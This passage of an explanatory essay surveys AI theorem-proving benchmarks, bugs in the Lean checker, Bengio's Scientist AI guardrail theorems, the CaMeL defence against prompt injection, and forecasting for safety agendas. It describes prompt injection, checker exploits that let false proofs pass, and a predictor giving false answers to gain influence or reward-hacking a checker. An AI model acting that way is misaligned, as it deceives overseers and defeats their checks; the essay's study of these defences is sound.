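VERINA shows how poor models were at proofs in mid-2025. Its tasks are in Lean, and the typical program is nine lines long. In Ye and colleagues' first published results, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but a valid proof for only 3.6%. In a later version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 reached 72.6% for code and 4.9% for proofs. A model trained specially for theorem proving reached 11.2% for proofs on the first try, and 20.1% when allowed 64 corrections.

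In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages:

| Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (Rust) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |
| VERINA's tasks only, in Lean | 15.3% | 25% |

Tegmark quoted 82%, 44% and 27% in his talk without mentioning that these figures combine the results of nine models. Someone using one model should expect the lower numbers. The 15.3% on VERINA's tasks is not directly comparable with o3's 4.9%, because these models had five attempts and could rewrite the program to make it easier to prove.

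Bursuc and colleagues thought Lean scores were low mainly because developers had trained the models on proofs about mathematics rather than programs. In an older Dafny test, people had already written the code and the model only had to get it through the verifier. The best score on that test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, or 96% for all the models combined.

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and production software is harder. In March 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit that works with Tegmark, presented a benchmark taken from curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, reports that GPT-5-mini could reproduce 17 of 65 Lean proofs about this library. Human experts sometimes needed days to verify one of the library's functions.

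Two months later, Tan split hard proofs into smaller steps and let the model repair each one. This raised the pass rate on a small set of Lean tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% and solved 7 of 42 VERINA tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Tan described the first results as weak on tasks from the cryptography library, which require working across a whole codebase.

These scores probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026, because GPT-5-mini was a small model from 2025 and much stronger ones had appeared since.

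### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

The clearest sign of the stronger models' ability comes from mathematics. By September 2026, Anthropic had announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

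The seL4 project took about 25 person-years and produced 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a proof as long as the one for Fermat's theorem would take about 1,600 person-years. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. Anthropic's model Claude could also draw on a proof that mathematicians had already written, while the seL4 team had to invent its own.

Fermat's theorem is also unusually easy to specify, since it fits on one line and nobody disputes what it means. But Tan notes that in an earlier Lean project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, expert mathematicians spent a month just translating the statement of the key theorem.

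### Verified software and the bugs around it

Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that verifying part of the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work about four or five times faster.

In a more surprising project, lean-zip, ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone would not be enough, because a compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, but the agents also proved properties of the compression format.

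kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent would not know that anyone had verified the code, and told the agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

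It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens archives had no proofs, and a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes could crash it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and could let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. As with CompCert in 2011, testers found mistakes only in parts that the proofs didn't cover or assumed to be correct.

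The messaging app Signal is a much larger target. Tegmark said in his talk that researchers were verifying it and that it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced the joint effort, Signal Shot, on 21 April 2026. Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people, according to De Moura (2026) in *Lean*. The partners want to verify both the protocol, which defines how phones exchange keys and messages, and the Rust code that implements it.

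Some of Signal's code already has proofs. The company Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) describes proofs about the core of new code that protects messages against future quantum computers. The proofs run automatically when engineers change the code, and flag changes that could, for example, make it crash. This partly answers the 1979 objection that real programs change too often to verify. But Cryspen wrote that verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away". The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* project covers curve25519-dalek, which Signal also uses.

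In his slides, Tegmark (2026) includes models of the protocol and of possible attackers in the first stage of Signal Shot. The gap in the 2005 Wi-Fi proof was in this kind of modeling.

Researchers have also started to ask whether proofs could protect AI systems themselves from intruders. A June 2026 report from RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether formal methods could, in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" on which AI runs. RAND has also paid for a practical test. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, two companies will use AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up secure connections in WireGuard, a popular tool for private networks. At seL4's rate this would take four person-years, but the companies hope to finish in days or weeks.

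Galois promises either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of what went wrong, and calls this a "win-win outcome". Either result would be useful to researchers, but the second would count against the prediction that proofs now take little effort to produce.

### Bugs in the checker

The checker's reliability matters more as AI makes proofs easier to produce, and AI has also become good at finding mistakes in checkers. On 22 July 2026, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found in Lean's kernel with the help of an OpenAI model. A malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted as a theorem. The practical danger was small because such a program already had easier ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

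Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. The disproof, written with help from AI, passed Lean's checks only because it exploited another kernel bug. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers fixed this bug an hour after somebody reported it.

This bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have the bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit this bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to fool both checkers, but less well against someone looking for a proof that does.

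In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For one unusual request, Lean's definition of the function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could then prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler, which would have warned a careful reader.

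An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into any of these bugs by accident, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof might find one, since training could lead it to a flaw in the checker just as it led Tan's models to weak specifications.

### Doubts that cheap proofs leave in place

Sceptics can no longer argue that people will never have the time to write long proofs. ARIA had already concluded this in 2025, when it stopped funding machine learning that it expected AI companies to develop anyway. The benchmarks and the Signal work leave more doubt about large, changing systems, but the trend favours the advocates.

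*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world, or side channels, which are leaks the specification does not mention. For example, a verified encryption program might reveal its key through how long it takes to run.

AI can help write specifications too. In VERINA, o3 wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks. But Ye and colleagues could calculate that score only because people had already written a correct specification for each task. Nobody has a reference specification for "this plan will not harm anyone", so a model's attempt would be much harder to grade.

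People still disagree about what needs to be proved, as the argument over DNA shows. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proving an arbitrary piece of DNA safe would mean simulating entire human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, for years. A defender replied that this was a straw man, because the proposals ask only whether somebody is using DNA synthesis to make something harmful. That narrower question is more manageable, but faster proofs don't help anyone define "harmful". Omohundro's own list of things to prove is broader and includes social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate.

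Tegmark still hopes to avoid some of these problems by having neural networks write out what they learn as verified code, which people would deploy instead of the networks. He says that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than send him along to steer. The approach suits rockets because engineers can state where the rocket should go and have good equations for how it moves. It is much less suited to recognising faces or giving medical advice, since nobody can write down exactly what the right answer is. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into such code, but none of the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks test this conjecture.

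The new proofs may also go unused where AI safety needs them. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026) noted a surge of interest in verified software early in the year, but its author's working assumption was that the gains would not extend to the security of AI systems.

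## Scientist AI and agents restricted by design, 2024 to 2026

People still have to say what counts as harm, however quickly AI can write proofs. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, wants to build an AI that can predict harm without a formula for it. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by promising much less. Their system, CaMeL, controls only what an AI agent may do with the data it reads.

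### Letting the most worried theory decide

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and a guardrail has to allow or reject it without knowing exactly how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, gave the guardrail a list of theories about the world. Each theory starts with a prior, the probability that it is the true one. As data come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated probability, the posterior. Each theory also gives a probability that the action will cause harm. For example (the numbers are invented):

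| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average risk is about 2.6%, but if C is true, the real risk is 40%. Bengio and his co-authors therefore used the highest risk given by any credible theory. Their main inequality is:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the credible theories

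The guardrail ranks all the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as credible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is 0.1, B is credible because its posterior of 25% is more than a tenth of the combined 95%, but C is not, so the limit is 2%. If α is 0.01, C is also credible and the limit is 40%.

The inequality holds for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory. The true theory must therefore be on the list from the start, and the guardrail must calculate the posteriors correctly. The result holds even if the data depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the observations are independent and all come from the same source, then with enough data the guardrail needs to check only the theory with the highest product of posterior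 and risk, which here is C, but this theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

The condition on α is strict. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the guardrail requires 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. A theory that is almost certainly false could then block an action. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so nobody can be sure that a chosen α is small enough.

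The researchers tested the guardrail in a game where an agent picks among ten slot machines up to 25 times. A payout above a set limit makes the machine explode and ends the game. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

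Bengio and colleagues listed six open problems, including how to avoid extreme caution and how to calculate the posteriors efficiently. They also asked how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates the posteriors, since an agent might learn to exploit those errors.

### An AI that explains and predicts

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail for AI agents, and to help design smarter AI safely.

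The Scientist AI proposal contained no equations and gave no date or probability of success. Its boldest claim was that the system would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal that June to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero had $40 million from philanthropic backers. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said the philanthropic money was about US$35 million and that LawZero was negotiating with governments for much more.

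Bengio explained in the interview that the training data would separate what people say from what is true. Most text would enter the system as a fact about a person, such as "Somebody wrote that the Earth is flat". The direct form, "the Earth is flat", would be for hypotheses and for data such as checked proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the system would have to estimate the probability that it is flat, and also consider other explanations, such as that the writer belongs to a group with false beliefs. Users would then ask questions in the direct form to get the system's estimate of what is true, instead of what a person would say.

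He also rejected part of the usual approach to guaranteed safety, calling it "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society. Scientist AI would instead use a description of the harm in ordinary language and treat any ambiguity as uncertainty, which should make the guardrail more cautious. This removes the need for a formula but adds the system's understanding of the word "harm" to the trusted base.

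### The safety theorem of July 2026

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) asked how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount.

They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem is:

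P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a million. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the overall dangerous share is too. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part. Bengio and his co-authors argue that they are but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

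They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000. They call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independence.

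However, the conclusion depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If 1% of predictors have a blind spot for slow emotional manipulation, and this one flaw causes all 10,000 mistakes, then R is at least 1%. Neural networks often make related mistakes, so the tiny number is weak evidence about real networks.

R is also hard to measure. In the interview, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. But the theorem also requires dangerous predictors to be rare among accurate ones, and a random network is almost never accurate. His team suggests searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training scores. This search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

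The 2026 theorem is also weaker in one way than the 2024 inequality. The inequality limits the risk under the true theory, whereas the theorem judges harm by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the ideal reasoner will miss it, and a predictor that causes it may still count as safe.

Small risks can also add up. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of a disaster by 1% and these effects multiply, the odds could be about 21,000 times higher after 1,000 answers, which would turn a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The researchers therefore assume separately that the whole series of answers stays within the agreed limit, and say that anyone who deploys the system must check this.

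### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

A system built to predict well might act to make the world more predictable. It could, for example, give a false answer that leads people to supply it with more computers. Bengio thinks this problem comes from rewarding a system for its future success. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, and its developers would not use the effects of its answers to train it or to choose between versions. The team calls this consequence invariance.

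This removes one clear reason for a predictor to seek influence. Goals could still arise by accident, which is why the theorem requires C to be small. The team acknowledges that the formal version of the requirement is hard to check from the outside. The design also doesn't fully solve the problem of finding out what a network has learned. The system has to state its reasons in ordinary language, but it may also encode beliefs that never appear in its statements.

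Publishing a prediction can make it true. If people trust the predictor enough, either candidate in an election might win because the predictor said they would. The predictor would therefore estimate what would happen if it published a given answer. Separate, openly written rules would determine which answer it gives when several are equally self-fulfilling.

Another objection is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio now plans to do this, with safety questions built in. This substantially changes the emphasis of the 2025 proposal, which presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. He says that similar mathematics will cover the new version, but the July theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on the predictor.

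### Competing with agents, and arriving in time

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised an old worry that pure predictors will be less capable because they cannot run experiments. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would teach, and that the system could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. He expects it to be more capable than today's models given the same data and computing power, because it would reason in a more structured way. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in the method. Bengio answered that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

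The estimates might also take too long to become accurate. Exact Bayesian reasoning is usually intractable, and the accuracy results in the July paper apply as data and computing power grow without limit. The team replies that a system can leave a safety margin and refuse to answer when it is unsure. This is sensible for a single question, but in the 2024 slot-machine game, an agent with a very cautious guardrail achieved little.

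Timing is also a problem, because Bengio wants to start with a simple guardrail and thinks the agent version "might take more years than months". The guarantees also require training a model from scratch, which LawZero cannot afford at the scale of the leading companies. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper but loses the guarantee, so the theorem will probably not apply to the first useful version.

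LawZero has published little evidence about how Scientist AI performs, and its research page describes no test of a trained version. The page does describe an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected when researchers had disturbed their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but it does not test the new design. The July paper sets out requirements for relabelling the training data, but not a finished procedure.

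Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also planned to fine-tune larger models and measure whether they became less deceptive. In early experiments, most of the open models had done worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, which makes it harder to show that LawZero's method preserves ability. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks.

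### How Bengio's confidence rose

In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how to fix the problem (*AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest…*, 2026). In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a new theorem in more careful terms.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 2024 paper, as later revised | How to design AI with quantitative safety guarantees "remains an open problem" |
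| February 2025 | Scientist AI is "trustworthy and safe by design" |
| January 2026, to Goldman | "Very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible, and more optimistic "by a big margin" |
| 2026, before the July paper, to 80,000 Hours | Mathematical conditions would make the chance of harm from the AI's own goals "vanishingly small" |
| July 2026, LawZero | A formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee" |

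None of these statements gives a probability that the project will succeed. Bengio told Wiblin that his optimism had grown mostly because of about eight months of mathematical work. That work made the conditions for safety more precise, which is progress, but it did not test whether a trained network meets them. In Ord and colleagues' formula, most of the remaining risk is in the second term, which covers the case where the argument is unsound.

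Bengio also argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. This argument is a good reason to fund a promising idea, but it does not make the idea more likely to work. Wiblin pointed out that other researchers might use the same effort to cut a 50% risk to 10% by fixing the worst problems in current systems. That reduction would be worth four times as much as cutting the last 10% to zero. Bengio wanted people to do both.

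Bengio was optimistic about the method but not about the world's use of AI. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The two views are compatible, because a safe design helps only if somebody builds it in time and the leading developers adopt it.

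### CaMeL stops data from giving orders

An AI agent that reads e-mails or web pages may mistake text in them for instructions, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection. CaMeL protects against this through the way the agent is built. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes the design, which works roughly like this:

1. One language model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program.
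2. A second language model reads the untrusted data and extracts the values that the plan needs, such as a name or a date.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the interpreter uses a tool, such as one that sends e-mail, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Dana's address in some meeting notes and send her the budget. Nothing in the notes can add a step to the agent's plan. If the notes contain the wrong address, the agent may try to use it, but a policy that lets only approved readers receive the budget will block the message.

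CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot rewrite the plan and that values reach tools only as the policies allow. This assumes that the interpreter works, the labels are right and the policies match what people want. But neither language model has to recognise malicious instructions, because CaMeL treats the models as black boxes, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

With CaMeL, a summary of a web page may still repeat a false claim from the page. If two people are both approved to read the budget, the wrong one could still receive it. The first model might also misunderstand the request or write a harmful plan of its own, so CaMeL does not address Bengio's worry about hidden goals.

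The protection makes the agent less useful. The agent has to plan before it reads, so it is poorly suited to a request such as "do whatever this e-mail asks". Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will block some harmless actions. Researchers can measure the loss with AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, by comparing how many of the same tasks agents complete with and without the protection.

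Follow-up work has concentrated on the parts of CaMeL that people have to trust. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features still prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with limits on how often a loop can repeat. CaMeL's original policies run only when the agent is about to use a tool, so a task may fail halfway through. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It also covers liveness, meaning that something required eventually happens.

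### A broad aim and a narrow property

Scientist AI is supposed to recognise almost any harm that people can describe, while CaMeL only enforces rules already written for it. This makes CaMeL much easier to judge. An engineer can read a policy, inspect the interpreter and find a case where the wrong data got through. Nobody can inspect R or C this way, and a predictor with a rare but dangerous flaw might pass every test before deployment.

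Both designs could protect against prompt injection. Scientist AI would record an instruction in a document as something that somebody wrote, so it should not treat the instruction as an order. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but leave the question to future work. Prompt injection would make a good early test of Scientist AI, because researchers could compare the two designs on the same tasks without first agreeing on a definition of harm.

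## How to state confidence in a guarantee agenda

Most guarantee agendas are harder to judge than CaMeL, and their founders have often expressed confidence with phrases that nobody can score later. Dalrymple called his four hypotheses "quite plausible", and Bengio said he was "very confident". Dalrymple's 30% was a rare exception.

Funders could compare agendas much more easily if every proposal followed these rules:

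1. Name the property, the systems it covers, every assumption and the trusted base.
2. Give separate probabilities for the theorem, for the assumptions and for delivery by a date.
3. Show how the figures combine.
4. Say what would lower each figure.
5. Publish every revision, with the reason for it.

Few guarantee agendas have tried this, so most of the evidence for the rules comes from research on forecasting and from safety engineering.

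### Saying what the promise covers

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to assess the accuracy of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It was hard to learn much, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. A promise of "safe transformative AI" has the same problem, whereas a promise that a controller keeps the pressure in a particular water network below 8 bar is precise enough to judge.

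Naming the systems covered also prevents a common confusion. One critic of guaranteed safe AI complained that its advocates limit it to closed, well-understood areas when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. These two arguments often come from different advocates, but a funder still needs to know which systems a grant would cover.

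Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind their safety estimates so that regulators and the public can challenge them. The stated assumptions should cover even mundane components such as sensors and compilers, because most of the failures in verified software came from parts whose correctness was assumed in the proofs.

A proposal should state both a proved bound and the confidence in it, since they are different numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose predictions of sunshine come true 95% of the time, where the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. A developer can often justify more confidence by making a weaker claim, for example by replacing "this system poses no cyber risk" with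 a limit on the chance of losses above a stated sum.

### Why one figure is not enough

Ord and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying three probabilities: that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. For a guarantee, the first two are confidence in the assumptions, and the third is confidence in the theorem. If the three probabilities are 99.9%, 95% and 99.9%, the argument is about 95% likely to be sound, and nearly all the doubt is about the model.

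Past error rates give a rough starting point for how much confidence to place in proofs that only people have checked. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Machine-checked proofs deserve more confidence, though the bugs found in Lean in 2026 are a reason to stay below 100%.

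A guarantee agenda needs a separate probability for delivering in time, because a plan can become less likely to work in time even as its proofs get easier, as happened with ARIA's plan. A single overall probability might stay the same while its parts moved in opposite directions.

Stating the figures separately also lets different people check each one. A logician can assess the theorem, engineers who know the equipment can assess the assumptions, and a funder can compare the delivery date with how earlier projects turned out.

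### Four steps and one probability

Suppose a team wants to prove that an AI controller will keep the pressure in a town's water network within safe limits. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its modelling tools will work. If they do, there is a 60% chance that engineers will accept the resulting model of the network. If the engineers accept it, there is a 50% chance that the team will find a proof by the end of 2028. If the team finds one, there is a 40% chance that the town will be using the controller by the end of 2029. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

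The team can multiply these figures because each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If it had judged each step on its own, the answer could be badly wrong. Suppose that every step depends on how good AI assistants become, and that good and poor assistants are equally likely:

| Step | Judged on its own | With good assistants | With poor assistants | Given that earlier steps succeeded |
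|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools work | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Engineers accept the model | 60% | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| The team finds a proof | 50% | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| The town uses the controller | 40% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| All four | 6% if multiplied | 51% | 0.03% | 26% |

The real chance of success is now 26%, more than four times the product of the steps' separate probabilities. If the first step succeeds, the assistants are probably good, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed too.

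Progress on one step can also make another harder. For example, engineers may prefer a more detailed model, but proving anything about such a model is harder. The four separate figures alone are consistent with any overall probability between 0 and 40%.

### Whether long chains push estimates too low

Some people distrust this kind of multiplication altogether. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, takes its main example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

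The entry gives several reasons why such estimates come out too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps succeeded. They avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the total estimate. They forget there may be other routes to the same result. In the water example, the team might find a proof using somebody else's modelling tools. A sceptic who wants a low number can also always think of more steps.

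One famous surprise is weak evidence of a general bias, and Arbital accepts that Silver's low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Psychologists have also found an opposite bias. In a 1974 passage quoted on Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and do not reduce it enough.

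People who guess the overall chance of success directly probably tend to guess too high, while those who multiply many cautious guesses probably end up too low. A team can make both estimates and explain why they differ. It should also multiply as few steps as it can and mention any other way the agenda could succeed.

The same arithmetic makes high confidence hard to reach in ordinary safety arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a seven-part argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline within a week. Being 95% sure of this conclusion would require being about 99.3% sure of each part. When the figures for the parts were between 60% and 90%, confidence in the conclusion was 17%. The calculation treats the parts as independent, although the same staff and budget may support several of them. It also gives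 more thorough arguments lower totals, because each added claim that is less than certain reduces the result.

### How good people are at forecasting projects

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has tested its own forecasts. It began recording numerical predictions in early 2016 so that it could check them later, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can write down predictions with a probability and a date. One prediction, assigned a 70% probability, was that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018.

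*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false. Their probabilities mostly matched how often the predicted events happened. However, only slightly more than half of the predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true, though there were just eight of those.

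Prieto also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, only a little better than always saying 50%. They knew roughly how unsure to be but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

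This record has weaknesses. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and the ones they had scored may not be typical of the rest. Long-range forecasts were as accurate as the others, but only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided questions that seemed too hard.

These forecasts were also mostly about other people's work. Researchers do much worse when they forecast their own. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the leaders of 740 newly registered trials and later checked the available results. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, how likely each paper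 was to be accepted.

| Forecast about their own work | Typical forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's main result will favour the treatment | 60% | 43% |
| The trial will recruit as many patients as planned | 79% | 43% |
| The trial will finish on time | 72% | 13% |
| The conference will accept the paper | 70% | 26% |

The trial leaders were far more wrong about deadlines than about the science. The test was strict, since a trial that finished a day late counted as a failure. But giving every trial a 27% chance of finishing on time, the usual rate for similar trials, would have earned a much better Brier score, 0.14 compared with the leaders' 0.52. Only about one in six of the invited leaders replied, so the others may have predicted better or worse.

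The conference authors were overconfident even though the survey had told them that about 21% of papers had been accepted over the previous four years. They also had no reason to exaggerate, since nobody involved in the review would see their answers. Grant applicants do have a reason to exaggerate, so their figures may be further off.

A funder should usually expect a guarantee agenda's stated probability of delivering to be too high. MIRI's forecasts about its own research are a counterexample, since they were slightly pessimistic, though MIRI graded them itself. There have been too few guarantee agendas to know how often they deliver, but a team can at least start from how often it met its own earlier deadlines and then explain why this time should be different.

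### How safety engineers record their doubts

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long had to explain why they believe a system is safe. Many write a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. An assurance case is the same kind of argument but may also cover other properties, such as security.

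A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test result or a proof. Lee and colleagues point out that this works best for systems that stay the same. Developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on somebody else's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Anyone who gives a guarantee for such a system should therefore state which version it covers and when it expires.

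In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers search for "defeaters", specific reasons the argument in a safety case might be wrong. They record each one in the safety case and must then show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Until then, they must treat the main claim as unsupported.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people, recruited through their own contacts, who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often used review by colleagues, defeaters (written doubts about the case) and checklists, and they were wary of numerical methods.

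A guarantee agenda could keep the same kind of record. For the water network, one entry might read "the pipe survey may be out of date", followed by what the team did about it. The record would also make later revisions easier to explain, because the team could point to the doubt that had grown or disappeared.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

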